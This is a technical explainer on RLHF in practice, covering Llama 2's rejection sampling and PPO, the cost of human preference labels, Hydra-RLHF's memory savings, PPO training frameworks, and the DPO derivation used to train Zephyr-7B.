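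### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. The model generates K answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and Meta fine-tunes the model on the best answer with the ordinary SFT loss.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the moon prompt and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. The team keeps only the last one. The median score is 0.7, so the potential gain from training on the best answer is 0.5. Increasing K, the number of answers sampled, raises the maximum but leaves the median roughly unchanged, so the potential gain grows, as does the compute needed to generate the answers.

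Rejection sampling needs no critic, and generation, scoring and training can run one after another, so peak memory need not exceed that of SFT. The drawback is that all the answers in a round come from the model as it stood at the start of that round, whereas PPO generates new ones as the policy changes.

Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the selected answers. Up to V3, each version was trained only on samples from the previous version, and some skills got worse. V3, for example, was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds largely solved the problem.

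For the last version, Meta ran PPO on top of rejection sampling. The reward was normally the helpfulness score, but the safety score replaced it if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if the safety score fell below 0.15. PPO ran for 200 to 400 rounds. At about 330 seconds per round for the largest model, that comes to about 18 to 37 hours, whereas collecting the labels had taken at least 14 weeks.

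On about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons a tie, so the two were roughly level. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

### Why the labels had to be renewed

A reward model learns to tell apart the answers that labellers have seen. Early in training, many pairs might contrast a clear answer with a rambling one. Once the policy stops rambling, that distinction no longer helps, and the policy may have developed new habits, such as needless warnings, that no labeller has judged. Meta's team wrote that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly in this situation, so before each new round of tuning they collected comparisons of answers from the latest models.

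The team trained the final reward models on all the batches of labels, old and new, plus some public data. They saw no harm from the public data, even though other models had written the answers in it.

As the models improved, labellers found it harder to choose between responses. The share of pairs graded "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. The reward models did little better than chance on the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, so Meta learned less from each label even as it bought more of them each week.

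Meta continued to use fresh answers in its comparisons for Llama 3. For image tasks, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pool of the best recent models that the team updated weekly.

### Buying from a vendor

Most teams that want human comparisons buy them from a data company, which recruits and manages the labellers. Lambert's RLHF Book (2026 version) describes the process. The buyer and the company first agree on detailed written instructions. In a typical six-week contract of about $500,000, the early batches are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

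A team without a working training pipeline may see no improvement, but batches keep arriving with answers from models the team doesn't trust. Delaying the contract is also difficult, because vendors schedule their labellers weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a final model.

New and small buyers are also at a disadvantage because vendors have too few labellers to meet demand and give priority to large budgets and well-known names. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so a university group that wants its work to be reproducible has to negotiate an exception.

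The process also takes staff. Lambert estimated in *Llama 2*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, that one to three people could release a good instruction-tuned model, but that RLHF of this kind might need at least six to ten, partly because of the work with outside companies. Specialist labels are even harder to get. In *Llama 2*, a Latent Space podcast episode about the release, he suggested that the model might be weak at code because labelling companies had so few people who could program.

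### What a comparison costs

Published prices vary by more than a factor of ten. The lowest come from researchers who hired crowd workers directly. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports paying $720 for 2,000 comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, or $0.36 each. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimates $0.67 for a 304-word example, at Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives ¥6.3, about $0.88 at the time, for a pair judged by three people.

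Estimates for Llama 2 are much higher. Lambert first put the bill at $20 million, then corrected this to at least $8 million because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* later gave a range of $6–10 million, extrapolated from known contracts. That is about $4 to $7 per comparison.

| Basis for the price | Per comparison | 10,000 comparisons | Llama 2's 1,418,091 |
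|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | $0.36 | $3,600 | $510,000 |
| Google Cloud's rate, 304 words | $0.67 | $6,700 | $950,000 |
| Three labellers per pair | $0.88 | $8,800 | $1.2 million |
| Estimate from vendor contracts | $4–7 | $40,000–70,000 | $6–10 million |

Length explains part of the gap. A Llama 2 labeller had to read roughly 1,000 tokens (about 775 words) of dialogue and answers, which would cost about $1.70 at Google's rate. The rest presumably covers writing the prompts, screening and checking the labellers, and the vendor's profit.

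At $4 to $7 each, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy between 70,000 and 125,000 comparisons. A small team could pay for 10,000, enough to train a usable reward model by Gao and colleagues' measure. It would struggle to pay for a new set each time its model changed, which is one reason many teams use AI feedback instead.

### Agreement between labellers

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, agreement between labellers was 69–70% when both answers responded to the same prompt. Agreement fell as low as 62% when the answers responded to different prompts and the labellers had to decide which one suited its own prompt better.

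Other researchers report agreement corrected for chance, on scales where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives 0.27 for a dataset with four labels per pair and 0.39 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2. When Meta had people rate the finished Llama 2 models, agreement was 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.70 to 0.95 for safety, where the guidelines left less to personal judgement. The two papers used different statistics, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

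Disagreement lowers the value of each label. If all pairs are equally hard and labellers' errors are independent, a single label from InstructGPT's labellers is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 93% of the time. At 62% agreement, these figures fall to about 75% and 84%. A buyer would therefore need three labels from labellers with 62% agreement to match one from InstructGPT's, so labels with a lower unit price can cost more overall.

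Disagreement also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Even one that always picked the favoured answer would match only 84% of single labels from the first group. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* reports that reward models reach 65–75% on held-out labels in practice, and attributes the limit to training data that mixes many people's preferences. Majority voting reduces random error, but where labellers' tastes differ, it discards the minority's view.

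### Public datasets

A team can avoid the vendors by using published data. The table compares the main public datasets with Meta's private one.

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 2022 | 122,387 | Yes |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 2022 | 43,966 | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | No |
| Nvidia, HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 | Yes |
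| Nvidia, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | Yes |

Anthropic's two datasets combined are smaller than Meta's final weekly batch. They are also old, and their answers are short. Answers in the helpfulness set average 88 tokens, compared with 234 in Meta's data.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is smaller but closer to current uses. Code makes up 22% of it, languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%, all labelled by specialists. It reports agreement of 0.89, compared with 0.39 for HelpSteer2, but this was measured after its makers removed outlying labels and samples with high disagreement. At $4 to $7 per comparison, a dataset of this size would cost $160,000 to $280,000, but anyone can download it free.

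The answers in the public sets come from other models, so these sets can't replace fresh comparisons of answers from a team's own model. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Sales of human data kept growing after Llama 2. Forbes put the annualised revenue of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, at about $250 million in early 2022 and $750 million in late 2023. Bloomberg later reported revenue of about $870 million for 2024 and an expected $2 billion for 2025.

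Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that spending on labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the compute used to train that year's leading models. The ratio probably overstates labelling's share of a developer's budget, because it compares the vendors' revenue, which at Scale AI includes defence work, with the cost of the final training runs of a few models, excluding the experiments that preceded them.

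What developers buy has also changed. In the RLHF Book, Lambert says that human data work now focuses mainly on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, he adds that the industry has become far more complex, with vendors also supplying environments in which models practise tasks. Companies still buy plain comparisons, partly to test models. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on users' choices between two answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies.

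An expert task costs much more than a comparison. Zhu and Kang assume $100 per task. At that price, the 600 examples used to train SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would cost $60,000, while the compute for training cost $360. The $100 is a guess, but even at $10 per task the data would cost about 17 times as much as the compute.

An expert task can be worth its higher price because it stays useful for longer than a comparison. A comparison covers two particular answers, so it becomes less useful when the model stops writing answers like them. Developers can use a problem with a checkable solution to score any answer from any later model. They can do the same with a grading rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that a language model applies to each new answer. Both remain useful until models solve the task reliably, and then developers need harder tasks.

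## Hydra-RLHF: fitting PPO into limited GPU memory

By 2023, anyone could download Anthropic's preference pairs and a capable 7-billion-parameter base model for free, but running PPO on them was much harder. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi et al., 2023) estimated that existing open software often reached less than 5% of the speed the hardware allowed. On a server with eight 40 GB GPUs, one such system, Colossal-AI, could train a policy of at most 6.7 billion parameters. In Hydra-RLHF, published the same year, Microsoft researchers tried to reduce the memory PPO needs.

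### Four models at once

PPO keeps four networks in memory at once. It trains the policy and the critic, which need 16 bytes per parameter. The reference and reward models stay frozen and need 2 bytes per parameter.

| Model | State | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | Trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
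| Reward model | Frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total before activations | | | 252 GB |

The 16-bit weights take up only 56 GB of this, and the other 196 GB hold the gradients and optimiser data of the policy and the critic. In *Lecture 4* of his course, Lambert gives the 56 GB figure as the reason PPO often has to spread its models over several GPUs or move some of them to ordinary memory.

By this sum, PPO needs 2.25 times the 112 GB that SFT needs. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), who introduced Hydra-RLHF in *Efficient RLHF*, estimate that the ratio is over three. Full PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama did not fit on their eight 80 GB GPUs, so they estimated its memory use at 220 GB per GPU by scaling up a measurement from a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

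Part of the gap arises because the paper's experiments used the first stage of ZeRO, which divides the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter among the GPUs but leaves all the weights and gradients on each one. With eight GPUs, a model in training takes 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per parameter on every GPU, or 38.5 GB. A frozen model still takes 14 GB, because it has no optimiser data to divide. The two trained and two frozen models therefore need 105 GB per GPU, which is 2.7 times the SFT figure and close to the paper's estimate of 112 GB.

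Most of the rest is the 101 GB of activations that the estimate includes and the 252 GB sum leaves out. This figure is probably the least certain part of the estimate, since the team measured only 12.5 GB of activations in a lower-memory version of PPO with the same batch size.

### LoRA

Most of PPO's memory goes to gradients and optimiser data, so the obvious saving is to train fewer parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

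W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, developers can add the product to W₀ and store a single matrix, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

A typical matrix in a 7-billion-parameter Llama has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. Santacroce and colleagues used rank 128 on all the linear layers, which gives about 320 million trainable parameters for the whole model. These take 5 GB at 16 bytes each. Adding 14 GB for the frozen weights brings the total for a model in training to 19 GB, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning.

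Hu, Shen and colleagues used LoRA to cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the 16-bit weights alone. LoRA can't reduce memory below the size of the weights on its own, and PPO uses four sets of weights.

### One network in four roles

Hydra-RLHF reduces the four sets of weights to one. The policy and the reference model both start as copies of the SFT model. If LoRA trains the policy, the two differ only in LoRA's small added matrices, known as an adapter. Switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model, so a second copy is unnecessary. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model and can share its weights in the same way. Santacroce and colleagues found that this sharing alone, which leaves two full networks, saved about 20% of the memory.

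To get down to one network, they trained the SFT model and the reward model together. The joint model has two output layers, one for the next token and one for the reward, and its loss on each preference pair is

loss = SFT loss on the chosen answer + γ · reward-model loss on the pair

Hydra-RLHF generally sets γ to 0.1. The data must consist of preference pairs from the start, so a team can't use an ordinary SFT dataset with one answer per prompt.

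PPO freezes the joint model and trains only the two adapters attached to it. The model generates an answer with the policy adapter on, and predicts the reward still to come with the critic adapter on instead. With both adapters off, one output layer gives the reference probabilities and the other gives the reward-model score.

The table shows memory per GPU and time per answer for Llama 7B. In the "joined" version, the policy and critic share one adapter.

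| Method | Full networks | Answers per batch | Models | Activations | Total memory | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 4 | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | – |
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |

Hydra-PPO uses no less memory in total than LoRA-PPO because the team used the freed memory to process four answers at once. This cut the time per answer by 65%. Updating the adapters took about 1.5 seconds per answer in both cases, so the whole gain came from generating and scoring, which fell from 17.2 to 4.9 seconds. A team with smaller GPUs could keep the batch at one answer. If activation memory shrinks in proportion, Hydra-PPO would need roughly 30 GB per GPU.

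### Quality on four benchmarks

GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | GPT-4-LLM (instructions) | Open-source assistant data | Reddit summaries | StackExchange | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.2% | 48.4% | 46.0% | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| LoRA-PPO | 48.8% | 49.0% | 55.5% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
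| Joint SFT and reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% | 42.6% | 53.2% | 48.5% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 50.4% | 52.1% | 43.1% | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| Hydra-PPO | 54.1% | 51.0% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Hydra-PPO has the best average, but its 61.6% on summaries doesn't match the paper's head-to-head results. In those, LoRA-PPO beat Hydra-PPO on summaries by 42.6% to 36.8%, and Hydra-PPO's average against all four methods works out at about 56%. Using that figure would lower its overall average to about 54%, still the highest in the table.

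Santacroce and colleagues suggest that a better reward model may explain the lead. On the open-source assistant data, the joint model predicted 85% of preferences correctly, compared with 77% for a separate reward model. With the smaller 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, Hydra-PPO did worse than LoRA-PPO, averaging 52.3% on two datasets compared with 56.6%, perhaps because a small model has too little capacity for both tasks.

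The experiments can't show how much LoRA itself reduces quality, because the team never ran full PPO. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenRLHF* that LoRA can reduce a model's performance, and they built software for training all the parameters.

Using a smaller critic and reward model also saves memory. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and Yao and colleagues paired their policies with a reward model of 350 million parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, a critic and reward model of that size reduce the four-model total from 252 GB to about 132 GB. The risk is over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues found that policies could improve for longer against larger reward models.

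### Why generation is slow

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 256-token answer therefore takes 256 passes through the policy, and each pass reads all the weights from GPU memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each pass reads 14 GB. An A100 GPU can read about 2,000 GB per second, so 256 tokens take at least 1.8 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

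During training, the whole answer already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in one pass. In Yao and colleagues' pipeline, generation made up about 20% of the computation but could take most of the time. Hu, Wu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of PPO's running time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Generating many answers together is faster because each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. Hydra-PPO was so much faster because the memory it freed allowed larger batches. Memory still limits the batch size, since the GPU also stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer in a key-value cache.

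### Training frameworks

Inference engines built for serving chatbots, such as vLLM, already solve much of this problem. They pack the key-value cache tightly and replace each finished answer in the batch with a new prompt immediately. In PPO, however, the policy changes after every round, so the engine needs new weights each time. Training and generation also work best with different splits of the weights across the GPUs.

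Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat switches the same GPUs between a training mode and a generation mode. DeepSpeed-Chat reports generation up to 9 times faster than with Hugging Face's standard software and 15 times faster than with Colossal-AI. Training a 6.7-billion-parameter policy on about 132,000 answers took 4.1 hours on eight A100s and cost about $132. The answers were only 256 tokens long, the reward model was small, and the price covers only the PPO stage.

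OpenRLHF places the four models on separate GPUs and runs generation with vLLM on dedicated GPUs. Hu, Wu and colleagues compared it with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned. The table shows how many seconds each took to process 1,024 prompts with 7-billion-parameter models on 16 GPUs.

| Step | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | 590 | 263 |
| Transfer new weights for generation | 66 | 4 |
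| Compute rewards and probabilities | 74 | 33 |
| Train | 126 | 171 |
| Total | 855 | 471 |

OpenRLHF was slower than DeepSpeed-Chat at training, where it used fewer of its GPUs, but it saved far more time on generation. For larger models, it was 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast overall.

At OpenRLHF's speed, 1,024 answers take about 2.1 GPU-hours. InstructGPT's PPO run used 256,000 answers, which would take a 7-billion-parameter model about 520 GPU-hours, or about $2,100 at the $4 per GPU-hour that Yao and colleagues paid. That is far less than the $40,000–70,000 a vendor might charge for 10,000 comparisons. For a small team, the main computing obstacle was therefore getting enough GPUs at one time rather than paying for the GPU-hours.

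When the models are on separate GPUs, some GPUs sit idle while others work. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the framework verl, gives an example in which the GPUs for the policy and the critic are idle a third of the time. verl can place the models on shared or separate GPUs and searches for the fastest arrangement. It also redistributes the policy's weights between training and generation without keeping a second copy. In the paper's tests, verl ran PPO 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on average and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF.

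Sheng and colleagues also compared the arrangements within verl, so other differences between frameworks did not affect the comparison. Sharing GPUs was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs, and separate GPUs only became worthwhile on larger clusters, so sharing is normally the better choice for a small team. During generation, splitting a 7-billion-parameter policy over two GPUs instead of eight cut the delay by 60%.

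Each team measured its own framework against older versions of its competitors, so the ratios can't be multiplied. Sheng and colleagues also made all answers the same length, which removed the benefit of replacing finished answers immediately.

Hugging Face's TRL library was designed mainly for ease of use. In 2024, its PPO trainer saved memory by merging the policy and critic or using LoRA, but Hu, Wu and colleagues list TRL as having no inference engine for PPO.

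### Implementation details

A PPO run that fits in memory can still fail without any error message. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with standard PPO. The reward rose and the loss settled normally, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored highly.

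Three other measurements gave earlier warning. The KL divergence from the SFT model grew, the answers became longer, and their perplexity fell, meaning the policy assigned increasingly high probability to its own text.

The team then tested the usual remedies one at a time. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising rewards and capping extreme values helped for a while, but longer runs showed signs of the same collapse. Only a KL penalty or a term that kept the policy's choices varied gave lasting stability. The reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of PPO results. The model was as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, yet PPO gave worse results when it started from the 200-step version.

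Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline and documented 25 implementation details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Several concern the special token that marks the end of an answer. Many programs also use this token as padding to make texts equally long. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the end token, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end token. If an answer reaches the length limit without one, its score is arbitrary, so the team replaced it with −1.

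The team also switched off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout gives the same token a different probability on each pass. PPO compares new probabilities with old ones, so dropout makes the policy appear to have changed even before the first update.

With these details in place, one learning rate worked for SFT, the reward model and PPO without a search. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 1-billion-parameter model was less reliable. Two of its four runs, which differed only in their random seed, reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and won less than 20% of comparisons. One of them wrote whole sentences without spaces. A small model takes less compute to practise on, but its failures may be weak evidence about how a larger one will behave.

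Lambert warns in his lecture that the hardest bugs are silent. A program may include the prompt's tokens in the loss, attach the reward to the wrong token, or use stored probabilities where it needs fresh ones. In the last case, the ratio of new to old probability stays near 1, so clipping never takes effect. He recommends tracking the share of tokens that PPO clips. A share of zero suggests a bug of this kind, and more than 50% means the policy is changing too fast.

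### What frameworks now handle

The memory and speed problems of 2023 now have standard solutions. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 frameworks, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. All 14 can speed up generation and divide updates among GPUs, and all but DeepSpeed-Chat can resume a run after a failure. Nvidia's NeMo RL scales from one GPU to thousands, according to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). Many newer recipes also use less memory by removing the critic, as GRPO does.

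Long answers have made generation harder to schedule. If every GPU waits for the slowest answer in a batch, most sit idle. Asynchronous frameworks let training continue while the slow answers finish, but some answers then come from an outdated policy, and too many outdated answers can make learning unstable.

Fast inference engines cause a related problem, because they compute slightly different probabilities than the training software does, especially when they use compressed weights. A program called FlashRL corrects for this by reweighting each token according to the difference, up to a limit.

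Frameworks give less help in deciding whether to keep the result of a run. Zhang and colleagues found tools for planning GPU use in only three of the 14 frameworks, and tools for choosing which version of a model to accept in five. None had tools for detecting harmful changes in behaviour that a rising score can hide, so teams still have to design those tests themselves.

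## Zephyr: replacing reinforcement learning with DPO

Hydra-RLHF and the training frameworks made PPO cheaper to run but kept all its parts. DPO, which a Stanford team published in May 2023, removes the reward model, the critic and the generation of answers during training. It trains the model with a loss on preference pairs, using almost the same software as SFT. Five months later, Hugging Face used DPO to train Zephyr-7B, a chat model that needed no human labels and outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on a common benchmark.

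### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already uses. For one prompt x, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over answers sampled from π, so they fit inside one average:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

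Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[ log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

minimise E[ log ( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] ) ]

This resembles a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. That expression is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), fixes this:

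Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Researchers knew this result before DPO, but it was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

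r(x, y) = β · log (π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The moon example can serve as a check. The reference model gave the two answers equal probability, and their rewards were 1.2 and 0.2. At β = 1, Z is 2.27 and the best policy gives the child-friendly answer 73% of the time. For that answer, the formula gives log(0.73/0.5) + log 2.27 = 0.38 + 0.82 = 1.2, which is its original reward.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Let y⁺ be the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Both respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

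P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = sigmoid( β · log [π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log [π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and applies the loss that reward models use:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β · log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) now serves as the reward, which explains the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. DPO and RLHF have the same best policy only under ideal conditions, where the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and the pairs contain enough information to determine the reward of every possible answer.

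### What one update does

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Sigmoid(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

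The gradient shows how the pair changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward β · log(π/π_ref), it is

−β · sigmoid(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the policy already separates the pair.

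| State of the pair (β = 0.1) | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partly learned (the example) | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Wrong way round | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| Well separated | +10 | −20 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

Pairs in the wrong order get the most weight, and pairs the policy has already learned get almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight, the model produced incoherent text, including a summary of a Reddit post that consisted mostly of the word "when".

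### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the cleanest test, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so the researchers knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence from the starting model. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

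"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on Reddit summaries, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58% of the time.

The third task was dialogue, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Anthropic's preference pairs. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers had no working PPO model for comparison, because they could not get a publicly available one to beat the untuned base model. That failure reflects the state of open PPO in 2023 more than the algorithm itself, and PPO did slightly better than DPO in later comparisons on the same data.

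### Why DPO waited until the autumn

Few teams used DPO in its first months, even though many were struggling to reproduce RLHF and most open chat models had received only SFT. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert says it took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings. His textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* singles out "surprisingly low learning rates". Lambert was on the Zephyr team, so this is partly a first-hand account.

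The learning rate in the original DPO paper was already low, at 1 × 10⁻⁶, and Zephyr's peak rate for DPO was half that, at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Zephyr's SFT rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a team that reused it for DPO would have trained at 40 times Zephyr's DPO rate.

The missing data arrived in October 2023 with UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled answers from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, describe how they built it:

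1. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, covering general requests, questions with false premises and standard language tasks.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models. They also gave each model a principle to follow, such as being honest, to make the answers more varied. This produced 255,864 answers.
3. GPT-4 read all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It worked from written descriptions of every score and had to give reasons.

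If every good answer came from one family of models, training could reward that family's style instead of quality. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues included both strong and weak models from the same family in the mix.

To check GPT-4's labels, three students judged 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (55–58%). Random answers would agree 33% of the time.

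### Training Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023) started from Mistral 7B, at the time the strongest open base model of its size. They first ran SFT on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. The model trained on the full collection produced capitalisation errors and disclaimers about having no personal experiences, even when users asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unwanted phrases and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

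For DPO, the Zephyr team turned each UltraFeedback prompt into one pair. They used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs too easy to tell apart. The final model had one pass of SFT and three passes of DPO, with β at 0.1.

A typical experiment took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. That is 32 to 64 GPU-hours, or about $130 to $260 at the $4 per GPU-hour that Yao and colleagues paid for PPO. If SFT and DPO counted as separate experiments, the final model cost twice as much. These figures exclude the team's time and any experiments not used for the final model.

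### Scores

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Parameters | Preference stage | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO, AI labels | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO, AI labels | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7 billion | None | 6.84 | – |
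| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | Rejection sampling and PPO, human labels | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | None | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | Not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench and came close on AlpacaEval, without anything like Meta's 1.4 million human comparisons. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Zephyr had a better base model than Xwin-LM, and WizardLM, which had ten times Zephyr's parameters, scored higher using SFT alone. Zephyr was also much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and code. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 61, compared with 70 for Llama 2-Chat.

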